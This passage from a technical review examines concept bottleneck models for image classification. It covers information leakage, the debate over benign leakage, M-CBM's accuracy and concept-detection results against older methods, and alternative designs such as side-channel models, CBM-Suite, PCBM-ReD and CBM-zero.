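| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the class is the object's shape, and the named concepts contain little information about it. The ordinary CBM still classified almost every image correctly, so most of its accuracy must have come from leakage. On CUB, the ordinary CBM retained as much withheld information as a standard network trained without concepts.

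Accuracy fell much less on the three photographic datasets, by two to four points, but leakage may still matter a lot there. The penalty removed hardly any of the withheld information on CIFAR-10 and about a third of it on CUB, where the estimates are also uncertain. A penalty that removed the rest might lower accuracy considerably more. The accuracy of the concepts themselves barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

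Reducing each score to present or absent is a blunter way to remove the extra detail. In experiments in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), this lowered an ordinary CBM's accuracy by only 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. These losses are small partly because the ordinary CBM's accuracy was already low, at 67.5% on CUB. M-CBM has not been tested with present-or-absent scores, though such a test would require only a new final classifier.

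Almudévar and colleagues argue that the Minimal CBM's lower accuracy is not a defect, because it shows that predictions depend less on information outside the concepts. Whether this justifies the lower accuracy depends on what the model is for.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. A concept list is complete if the image adds almost no information about the class once all the concepts are known, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. Real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every relevant concept. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly if it can use only the concepts it has. Its designers can either accept the lower accuracy or allow leakage, which lets the model use information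 from outside the list. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks few people would use a model that gave up so much accuracy, so it is better to allow leakage and control it.

On this account, language models do not solve the problem, because CBMs with automatically generated concept lists are still less accurate than black-box models. This step of the argument is weaker than the rest, because the lower accuracy can also come from poor concept detection or a sparse final layer, as happened with LF-CBM on ImageNet.

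Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions, and assumes that each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ has a part $\bar{C}_i$ that changes when a person corrects the concept and a remainder $R_i$ that does not.

- **Sufficiency:** $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$. Together, the remainders contain all the information about the class that the image has and the listed concepts lack.
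- **Localisation:** $I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$. Whatever a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that a person can correct, with no second copy elsewhere. The subscript $-i$ means all the other concepts.

To encourage this, training includes an extra loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which replaces every concept score with its true label and penalises the model if it then gets the class wrong. This directly encourages sufficiency, because the model has to combine correct concepts with any other information it has. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where it is already provided is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

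One experiment supports this idea. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept loss but repeatedly replaced the values of 22 neurons with true concept labels. The neurons' own values came to predict those concepts. On average, they ranked an image with the concept above one without it 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main experiment used a version of CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. An independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid CBM, which had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed activations and was trained with the extra loss, identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

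The two models also used the concepts in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga compared each model's five largest weights for each species, and on average 4.31 of the five were for the same concepts. By comparison, two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from these results that the usual measures give no reason to call the hybrid less interpretable. Its explanations are partial, but so are the independent CBM's, because both models lack the same concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models respond badly to corrections and that leakage could help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but treats the shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not address them further.

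### Testing the defence

The argument is convincing in one case, when the concepts are badly incomplete. Removing leakage then leaves a model that misidentifies half the birds, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has limited value.

The claim that the hybrid is just as interpretable is harder to accept. Its accuracy was nearly 26 percentage points higher, which is about a third of the birds it identified correctly. The 22 named concepts do not account for most of this gain. Comparing the five largest weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed activations contribute, because many small weights can add up, as they did in LF-CBM. A better test would measure the share of each class score that comes from the unnamed activations.

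The independent CBM lacks some concepts that would have helped it, but its explanation covers most of the information it used. The hybrid's explanation leaves out some of the information the model used, which is worse for someone checking whether a diagnosis rests on sound reasons.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested the two conditions directly in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, and still make larger errors after a person corrects a concept. The classifier may have learned to combine a particular wrong score with particular unnamed activations, so correcting only the score creates a combination it handles badly.

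In the proof, the harm can be arbitrarily large only because it is measured by squared error, which has no upper limit. The theorem also refutes less than it may seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the conditions alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the final classifier.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts from CUB and trained hybrid CBMs on each. With the extra loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But a person would rarely correct all 50, and in 91.2% of the random correction orders they tried, the model's predictions were at some point worse than before any correction. A further loss, which penalises the model whenever one more correction makes its prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

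These percentages include even small increases in average error, and most increases were small. At the worst point along the way, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054, whereas correcting everything raised it by 0.0198 in models trained without either extra loss. The defence therefore holds up fairly well in practice when training includes these losses. Harm was more common when the concept set left out more of what mattered for the class, which is the situation the defence is meant for.

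M-CBM meets the conditions only if its concept list is complete. It represents each concept by a single number, and correcting the concept replaces that number, leaving nothing to hold the extra information. $I(Y; R \mid C)$ is therefore zero, and sufficiency fails whenever a relevant concept is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga found this effect in practice in other single-number CBMs trained on AwA2 with nine of its 85 attributes. With the extra loss, they were more accurate than an independent CBM at first, but their accuracy dropped as corrections erased the leaked information.

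A hybrid also keeps its unnamed activations separate, so an explanation could list their contribution as "unnamed" and readers could decide how much to trust the rest. In M-CBM, any leaked information is part of the named scores, so its contribution appears under a name such as "black mask across eyes".

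## How close the converted model comes to the original's accuracy

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with LF-CBM, DN-CBM and the corrected VLG-CBM, whose object detector looks for every concept in every image. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, so they used two CLIP backbones, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The first number in each cell is the accuracy (%) at NCC = 5, where five concepts on average account for 95% of the contributions to a class score. The second is the average accuracy over NCC levels 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

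| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.67 | 79.37 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 / 71.09 | 61.44 / 67.55 | 64.29 / 67.30 | 62.20 / 69.08 |
| DN-CBM (ResNet50) | 38.21 / 48.98 | 35.38 / 54.61 | 39.85 / 52.85 | 46.71 / 57.24 |
| DN-CBM (ViT) | 48.12 / 66.19 | 43.92 / 56.08 | 42.47 / 53.56 | 60.23 / 69.98 |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 69.12 / 72.25 | 64.55 / 72.61 | 64.63 / 70.80 | too costly to run |
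| M-CBM | 73.70 / 74.18 | 72.75 / 75.51 | 70.14 / 71.54 | 72.18 / 73.64 |

M-CBM is the most accurate CBM in every column. At NCC = 5, it beats the best older method by 4.6 points on CUB, 8.2 on ISIC2018 and 10.0 on ImageNet. Its lead is much smaller in the averages.

### Longer explanations

The averages include NCC = 5, where the older methods do worst. Multiplying each average by six, subtracting the NCC = 5 result and dividing by five gives the average over the other levels, 10 to 30:

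| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 73.69 | 68.77 | 67.90 | 70.46 |
| DN-CBM (ViT) | 69.80 | 58.51 | 55.78 | 71.93 |
| VLG-CBM, corrected | 72.88 | 74.22 | 72.03 | – |
| M-CBM | 74.28 | 76.06 | 71.82 | 73.93 |

On CUB, LF-CBM is more than 15 points behind M-CBM at NCC = 5 but only 0.6 points behind at the higher NCC values. On ISIC2018, the corrected VLG-CBM has a slightly higher balanced accuracy than M-CBM, so it must have beaten M-CBM at one or more NCC values. Balanced accuracy is therefore a slight exception to De Santis and colleagues' claim that M-CBM is consistently the most accurate across datasets and NCC values. The difference is too small to matter, because with only about 1,500 test images, chance alone can move an accuracy by about two points either way.

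M-CBM's advantage is thus clearest when explanations are short. Accuracy is also most informative about the concepts there, since random words do about as well as real names on CUB at an NCC of about 10 or more. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, that three older kinds of CBM, including LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, were only marginally more accurate on CIFAR-100 than models that replaced the concepts with the same number of random directions in activation space.

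### The gap to the black-box model

M-CBM is less accurate than the black-box model on all three datasets. The last column shows how much more often it is wrong.

| Dataset | Gap at NCC = 5 (points) | Gap, average of six levels (points) | Increase in error rate at NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.97 | 2.49 | 13% |
| ISIC2018 | 6.62 | 3.86 | 32% |
| ISIC2018, balanced | 5.23 | 3.83 | 21% |
| ImageNet | 3.97 | 2.51 | 17% |

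On the ISIC2018 test images, the converted model makes about 100 more wrong diagnoses than the black-box model, which makes roughly 310. This is the largest gap among the three datasets, and ISIC2018 is the only medical one. De Santis told MIT News that "there is still a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy that needs to be addressed."

The small accuracy gap on CUB is weak evidence that the method would lose little accuracy on other datasets. Alshami and colleagues trained six supervised CBMs that scored 70% to 74% on CUB, compared with 73% for a black-box ResNet50. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of objects with labelled parts, the same six designs scored 52% to 83%, compared with 89% for the black-box model.

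De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM three times, and the results varied by only 0.05 to 0.21 points. But all three runs used the same labels from GPT-4.1, and repeating the naming and labelling could change the results more.

### Where the accuracy is lost

M-CBM can lose accuracy when the SAE misses something, when GPT-4.1 names or labels a concept badly, when the concept bottleneck layer fails to detect a concept, or when the final classifier may use only a few concepts. The SAE is the only one of these steps for which De Santis and colleagues measured separately how much of the black-box model's accuracy survives. Multiplying the black-box accuracy by the share that the SAE's reconstruction preserves gives a rough split of the gap at NCC = 5:

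| Dataset | Black-box model | With SAE reconstruction | M-CBM | Lost at the SAE | Lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 75.45% | 73.70% | 1.22 | 1.75 |
| ISIC2018, balanced | 75.37% | 72.99% | 70.14% | 2.38 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 73.56% | 72.18% | 2.59 | 1.38 |

By this estimate, the SAE accounts for about 40% of the gap on CUB, slightly under half on ISIC2018 and about two thirds on ImageNet.

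The total accuracy loss is not simply the sum of the losses at each step, because M-CBM's concept bottleneck layer works from the original activations and can recover information that the SAE dropped. This seems to happen on ImageNet, where M-CBM's accuracy averages 73.93% at NCC levels 10 to 30, slightly higher than the 73.56% estimated for the reconstruction. Some of the recovered information may be leakage.

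The SAE figures also come from different images than the final accuracies: De Santis and colleagues used validation images for the former and test images for the latter. The ISIC2018 validation set has only 193 images, so the SAE's loss in plain accuracy there, about 4% of the correct predictions, is roughly six images. For CUB and ImageNet, they took the validation images from the training data. The pretrained backbones had probably been trained on these images, so the loss on new images could be different.

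The accuracy lost by keeping explanations short is easier to estimate, because M-CBM's accuracy is known at different explanation lengths. The accuracy gap with the original model shrinks from 2.97 points at NCC = 5 to an average of 2.39 at longer lengths on CUB, from 6.62 to 3.31 on ISIC2018 and from 3.97 to 2.22 on ImageNet. Keeping explanations to five concepts therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap on CUB, half on ISIC2018 and 44% on ImageNet. These shares overlap with the share due to the SAE, because a longer explanation can make up for a concept the SAE missed.

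Two further experiments would better separate the causes of the accuracy loss, and neither needs new labels. Training the sparse classifier directly on the activations, as Oikarinen and colleagues did for LF-CBM, would show how much accuracy is lost to sparsity alone. Training it on the SAE's units would show how much is lost by replacing those units with named and labelled concepts.

### How well the models predict their own concepts

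De Santis and colleagues also had test images labelled for whether each concept was present, and measured how often images with a concept scored higher for it than images without it (the ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 50%).

| Dataset | VLG-CBM, corrected: all concepts | VLG-CBM, corrected: worst tenth | M-CBM: all concepts | M-CBM: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 62.03% | 45.60% | 90.04% | 79.05% |
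| ISIC2018 | 73.37% | 52.92% | 80.57% | 66.98% |
| ImageNet | – | – | 88.90% | 78.36% |

On CUB, VLG-CBM's worst tenth of concepts did worse than guessing, while even M-CBM's worst tenth averaged 79%.

These scores measure how well the backbone learns to reproduce the labels, not whether the labels are correct. Each method is tested on its own concepts, with labels from its own labelling model. If GPT-4.1 marked every bird with a dark head as having a black mask, a layer that detected dark heads would score almost 100% for "black mask across eyes". De Santis and colleagues write that high scores only mean the concepts are "internally consistent and learnable".

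Schmalwasser and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained LF-CBMs on synthetic images of simple shapes, for which the true concepts are known, using labels from three sources:

| Source of the training labels | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with the true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% randomly changed | 75% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% |
| DINOv3, a newer vision model | 85% | 58% |

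The model that agreed least with its own labels was by far the best at recognising the true concepts. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but a model can learn consistent errors as if they were part of the concept. All three models classified at least 99% of the images correctly, so class accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The labelling errors may be less severe on photographs, which are closer to what CLIP and DINOv3 were trained on.

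The choice of test images probably also favours M-CBM. Its labelled images activate an SAE unit either strongly or not at all, which leaves out most borderline cases. The concept bottleneck layer uses the same activations as the SAE, so these two groups should be fairly easy for it to separate. VLG-CBM, by contrast, has to rank all the test images, including the borderline ones.

Some of VLG-CBM's low scores reflect real weaknesses. Its concepts for skin lesions include "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which nobody could recognise in a picture of a lesion. De Santis and colleagues say that VLG-CBM's object detector may also label medical images less accurately than GPT-4.1, but they had no true labels to check this. Testing both methods against human labels for the same concepts would give a fairer comparison.

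### Whether the comparison is fair

LF-CBM and VLG-CBM used the same backbones as M-CBM, so differences in accuracy between the three come from the concepts, the labels and the training. DN-CBM is harder to compare because it uses CLIP backbones. These are larger than the ResNets (38 and 86 million parameters, against 12 to 26 million), but CLIP is a general-purpose model, while the ResNets had already learned to distinguish the classes in each dataset. De Santis and colleagues do not report the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on the CLIP backbones, so it is unclear how much of DN-CBM's low accuracy comes from its concepts and how much from CLIP. Stammer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing AnyBottle with a black-box model trained on the same backbone.

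The comparison with DN-CBM is still useful for someone who already has a good bird classifier, because M-CBM can convert that classifier, while DN-CBM would require switching to CLIP.

De Santis and colleagues had good reason to correct VLG-CBM, since the original could identify birds from one or two meaningless phrases. But unlike the corrected version, M-CBM takes its concepts from the backbone instead of a language model's list and labels images with GPT-4.1 instead of an object detector. The comparison cannot show which change made M-CBM more accurate. Using GPT-4.1 to label images for the concepts on VLG-CBM's list would separate the effects of the two changes.

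At NCC = 5, M-CBM with the open model InternVL3.5 was still more accurate than every older method on CUB and ISIC2018, but on ImageNet it was less accurate than both LF-CBM and DN-CBM with the ViT backbone. To beat the older methods on ImageNet, concepts extracted from the backbone therefore also need good names and labels.

De Santis and colleagues also introduced the measure they used to match explanation lengths. They give M-CBM's accuracy under the older, stricter measure, NEC, as well:

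| Dataset | M-CBM, NCC = 5 | M-CBM, NEC = 5 | Gap to black-box model at NEC = 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73.70% | 72.54% | 4.13 |
| ISIC2018 | 72.75% | 69.38% | 9.99 |
| ISIC2018, balanced | 70.14% | 68.97% | 6.40 |
| ImageNet | 72.18% | 71.23% | 4.92 |

NEC results are not reported for the other methods. But M-CBM at NEC = 5 is more accurate than any of the older methods at the looser NCC = 5, so its lead does not depend on using the new measure, NCC. The choice of measure matters more for the comparison with the black-box model, where the gap on ISIC2018 is 10 points under NEC and 6.6 under NCC.

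Other papers still use NEC, including *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Its method scored 34.6% on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than twice the score of its LF-CBM baseline. De Santis and colleagues reported 62.20% for LF-CBM on the same dataset at NCC = 5. The two papers used different backbones and different measures, so their accuracies cannot be compared directly, even for the same method.

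### No independent tests so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test or replication of M-CBM. The benchmark by Alshami and colleagues covers DN-CBM and four other unsupervised CBMs but not M-CBM. The "MCBM" it includes is the Minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues.

*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman et al.) confirmed the core ideas of DN-CBM, the closest earlier method, but could not fully reproduce its reported results. Many active units did not seem to match their assigned names. The paper's improved naming method produced more interpretable concepts in a user study, but accuracy was slightly lower.

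The code for M-CBM is public, and naming and labelling the concepts for CUB and ISIC2018 again would cost less than USD 60 at the prices De Santis and colleagues paid. A replication that also retrained the SAEs would show how much the accuracy varies when the whole conversion is repeated from scratch.

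## Other designs meant to close the accuracy gap

With explanations of about five concepts, M-CBM is three to seven points less accurate than the models it converts. Several other designs come closer to the accuracy of their own black-box models, and some match it. But in many of these designs, the class prediction also depends on information that the named concepts don't express. A smaller gap can therefore come from better concepts or from this additional information.

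### A vector for each concept

A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) proposed CEMs for datasets with few or incomplete concept labels, and claimed that they avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

For each concept $i$, the model computes two vectors from the image: $\hat c_i^+$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat c_i^-$ for the case that it is absent. A small scoring function turns the pair into a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

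$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^-$$

A linear layer predicts the class from the mixed vectors of all the concepts, and training is joint.

To correct a concept, a person sets its probability to 0 or 1. If the model gives "black mask across eyes" a probability of 0.1 for a bird that has one, setting it to 1 replaces the mixture with $\hat c^+$. Making such corrections at random during training teaches the final layer to respond to them.

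Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that CEMs are about as accurate as standard networks trained without concepts, or better. One of their test tasks shows why representing each concept with a single number can limit accuracy. The models had to sort photographs of celebrities into 256 classes using six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have only 64 possible combinations, so a classifier that received only "present" or "absent" for each could never predict more than 64 of the classes. To predict more, a model must use information that the six labels do not contain.

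The vectors can hold such information. Suppose the explanation gives the mask a probability of 1 for both a shrike and another masked bird. The model computes $\hat c^+$ anew for every image, so the vector could be (2, 0) for the shrike and (0, 2) for the other bird. With weights of 1 and −1, the final layer adds 2 to the shrike class's score for the first image and subtracts 2 for the second. The probabilities don't show this difference, and it remains even if a person confirms that the mask is present.

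Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw it as an advantage that vectors, as they expected, would preserve more of the image than single numbers do. In their view, the extra capacity is at least tied to a labelled concept, unlike a hybrid CBM's unnamed units. The drawback for readers is that the class prediction is no longer computed from the list of probabilities. Because the final layer is linear, readers can still add up how much each concept's vector contributed, but they can't find out which property of the image made the contribution large.

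### Side channels

A side channel carries extra information through units without names. The hybrid post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues has one, as does the hybrid with 500 unnamed activations that Espinosa Zarlenga trained on birds. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such models, including CEMs, with one formula:

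$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $c$ the concepts, $z$ the content of the side channel and $y$ the class. To switch the side channel off, they replace $p(z\mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every image. The prediction can then depend on the image only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which the model predicts the same class with the side channel on and off:

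$$\mathrm{SIS}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbf{1}\{y_x=\bar y_x\}\right]$$

where $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar y_x$ the prediction with the side channel off. If 600 of 1,000 test images keep their class, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but the inequality they use yields about 56% to 64%. The score also needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, two unrelated sets of predictions would agree about half the time.

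Four published designs and a simple linear one were tested on two datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted attributes such as "young". On MNIST-Addition, they predicted the sum of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets, which means they relied heavily on their side channels. They did so even on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts identify the digits and therefore fully determine the answer.

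Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the predictions with the side channel on and off. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained with this penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units, whereas with it the large weights belonged to named concepts such as "gray hair". This suggests that the model could have relied almost entirely on the named concepts with little loss of accuracy, but ordinary training did not favor using them.

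When concepts are missing, the penalty lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on its strength. Two other methods for encouraging models to use their concepts reduced side-channel use less than the penalty did. One randomly switched off the side channel during training, and the other trained the concept part to predict the class by itself.

A side channel can also make up for a final classifier that is too simple. Suppose a class consists of images that show exactly one of two concepts. No weighted sum of the two concept scores can separate this class from the others. A side channel can supply two extra units, "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", which a linear layer only has to add. On MNIST-Addition, the models with simple final classifiers were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. One design became almost perfectly accurate, with hardly any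 use of the side channel, when Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from a decision tree. Some of the accuracy gap that seems to come from missing concepts may therefore come from missing combinations of concepts. This matters for M-CBM too, because its final classifier is linear.

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 is a cruder test of what a model relies on. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding made an ordinary CBM substantially less accurate on CUB but barely affected the hybrids. On synthetic images whose concepts had no bearing on the class, the hybrids were no worse than a standard network, so a hybrid can be accurate even when its concepts are uninformative.

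A residual CBM can also try to convert the information in its side channel into named concepts, step by step. This keeps the explanation in words but loses some accuracy. In a comparison in *Concepts from Representations*, such a model averaged 83.39% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP activations.

### A non-linear encoder and a teacher

Tapli and colleagues designed CBM-Suite (2026) to narrow the accuracy gap while passing only named units to the final classifier. It replaces the concept layer of a CBM such as LF-CBM with a small network of two linear layers separated by a ReLU, and has the final classifier learn partly from a teacher model.

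The first change addresses the problem that a final classifier can undo a linear concept layer. In the paper's experiments, CBMs with linear layers throughout scored more than 85% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even when the concepts were terms from Roman law or random strings such as "hboxpfschan".

The teacher is a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. For a photograph of a shrike, it might give the shrike a probability of 80%, a mockingbird 15% and a hummingbird almost nothing. These numbers contain information about which species look alike, while the label says only "shrike". Training a model to match another model's outputs in this way is called distillation. In standard notation, the loss for the final classifier is

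$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{CE}(y,W_f\hat c)+\lambda\lVert W_f\rVert_1+(1-\lambda)\lVert W_f\rVert^2\right]+\beta\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{CBM}}\right)$$

CE is the usual classification loss, $\hat c$ are the concept scores and $W_f$ are the classifier's weights. The next two terms are an elastic-net penalty like M-CBM's. KL measures how far the CBM's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Before computing both sets of probabilities, the method divides the class scores by a temperature $T$, here 2 or 4, so less likely classes count for more. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two parts.

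On ImageNet100 with a ResNet50, where the teacher scores 91.30%, the two changes have opposite effects:

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The non-linear layer lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and distillation recovered 3.3 of them, so the finished model was still less accurate than the plain linear one. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, distillation raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, while the teacher reached 47.33%.

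The non-linear layer does make the concepts matter more. With random strings, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points, but it was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. Most of the accuracy therefore does not require meaningful concepts, and non-linearity alone does not stop leakage.

The mathematics gives no reason to expect that it would. For any number $a$,

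$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$$

so a network with a ReLU can reproduce any linear layer exactly if it has enough hidden units. What the scores contain depends mainly on what the layer learns to predict. In CBM-Suite, the targets are similarities between an image vector and the text vectors of the concept names, both computed by a vision-language model such as CLIP. Before normalisation, each target is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector. A classifier with enough of these targets can therefore recover much of the image vector, whatever the names are.

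Distillation trains only the final classifier, so it cannot add class information to the concept scores, but it can teach the classifier to make better use of leaked information. To imitate the teacher perfectly, the classifier would have to recover from the concept scores all the information the teacher uses from the activations. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled CBMs need further testing for leakage.

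The size of the gap also depends on which vision-language model supplies the targets. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet100, the gap is 5.7 points with targets from SAIL and 1.2 with targets from SigLIP. With the strongest backbone, Meta's Perception Encoder, the CBM reaches 96.14% with SigLIP targets, compared with 96.56% for the linear classifier.

The test with random strings used SAIL, so it does not show how much the concepts matter in these more accurate pairings. There is some reason to doubt that they matter much. Tapli and colleagues also propose a check of whether a concept list suits a dataset. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept similarities, convert them into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the entropy with SAIL was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law, while with CLIP it was 4.479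 and 4.480. On CUB with CLIP, Roman law had slightly lower entropy than the bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46). Accuracy can evidently be high with a vision-language model even when this check hardly separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones.

CBM-Suite's highest accuracies are hard to compare with other methods' results. It reaches 81.56% on ImageNet with the Perception Encoder, a far stronger backbone than M-CBM's ResNet50. Tapli and colleagues name the backbone for CBM-Suite's 86.73% on CUB as ResNet18 in one place and the Perception Encoder in another.

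### Rebuilding the image vector from concepts

*Concepts from Representations* (AAAI 2026) introduced PCBM-ReD, which resembles M-CBM in its first steps. A sparse autoencoder extracts concepts from CLIP, a multimodal model describes the images that activate each concept most, and a language model summarises the descriptions into names. The method then builds its final list greedily from the names that pass its filter. At each step it adds the concept whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of a sample of image vectors, skipping any concept that is a combination of those already chosen.

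M-CBM would now label images and train a concept layer. PCBM-ReD instead writes each image vector $I$ as a weighted sum of a few concepts' text vectors $c_j$, plus a remainder $\epsilon$:

$$I=\sum_j w_j c_j+\epsilon$$

It discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the sum. The class scores are then

$$W^\top\sum_j w_j c_j+b=\sum_j w_j\left(W^\top c_j\right)+b$$

so $w_j$ serves as the concept score and $W^\top c_j$ as the concept's weights for the classes. Nothing in the image vector reaches the classifier except through the concepts' coefficients. The comparison with a linear classifier on the same CLIP backbone is close:

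| Dataset | Linear classifier | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90% | 84.48% |
| CUB | 84.54% | 84.80% |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft types) | 64.03% | 62.95% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 83.18% | 81.39% |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 94.98% | 93.31% |
| Average of 11 datasets | 87.38% | 86.97% |

Accuracy losses are largest on specialised images, where general-purpose multimodal models may lack the right vocabulary. PCBM-ReD keeps CLIP's ability to classify images without any training examples for the task, averaging 69.73% accuracy against CLIP's 69.69%.

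The concepts themselves contribute to this result. With the rest of the method unchanged, average accuracy over three datasets was lower when the researchers took the concepts from a language model's list or from WordNet, a dictionary database. It was also lower with concepts extracted from a different image encoder. Accuracy levelled off at about 300 concepts.

The drawback is that a concept's score is less closely tied to whether the concept is present in the image. PCBM-ReD chooses each coefficient to help rebuild the image vector, and a text vector can do that even when its description doesn't fit the image. Among the published explanations, the top concept for a Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The second is "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which is also the top concept for a cock. PCBM-ReD limits the number of concepts per image, but the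 weights connecting concepts to classes are dense, so it doesn't give a short list of concepts for each class as M-CBM does.

PCBM-ReD also depends on CLIP's shared space for images and text, so a hospital with its own ResNet for skin lesions could convert that model with M-CBM but not with PCBM-ReD in this form.

### Leaving every prediction unchanged

PCBM-ReD would preserve the image vector exactly, with no remainder, if it had no limit on concepts per image and as many independent text vectors as the image vector has dimensions. CBM-zero, introduced by Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025) in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, is designed to preserve all the information. It connects the black-box model's activations to a concept space through an invertible map and expresses each prediction as a linear combination of concepts.

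If the map is linear, the final layer can undo it exactly, just as a classifier can undo a linear concept layer. The converted model then gives every image the same class scores as before, so its accuracy is identical by construction.

The construction does not guarantee that a concept score measures its concept, since the meaningless "pizza" and "lantern" scores also form an invertible map. Invertibility also rules out a real bottleneck, because the concept scores must keep all the information in the activations. Any conflict between accuracy and concepts then affects how well the scores match the concepts they are named after.

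The explanations may also be long. For a ResNet50, an invertible linear map would need at least 2,048 concept scores, and setting small weights to zero to shorten the explanations would change the class scores. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than other CBMs and comparable explanations. The better accuracy follows whenever the black-box model is more accurate than the other CBMs.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another conversion that preserves a frozen classifier's performance. The method was tested on more than 40 classifiers and needs neither CLIP nor images labelled with classes. Here too, unchanged performance is not evidence that the concepts are right.

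### Concepts for images and text

In most CBMs, the final classifier has a fixed set of classes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces this classifier with a second concept layer that works on text. The model, MM-CBM, converts both an image and a class name into scores for the same concepts, sets negative scores to zero, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The class score is the sum of the largest products, usually the top five, after normalisation. Users can add a new class by typing its name, without retraining the model.

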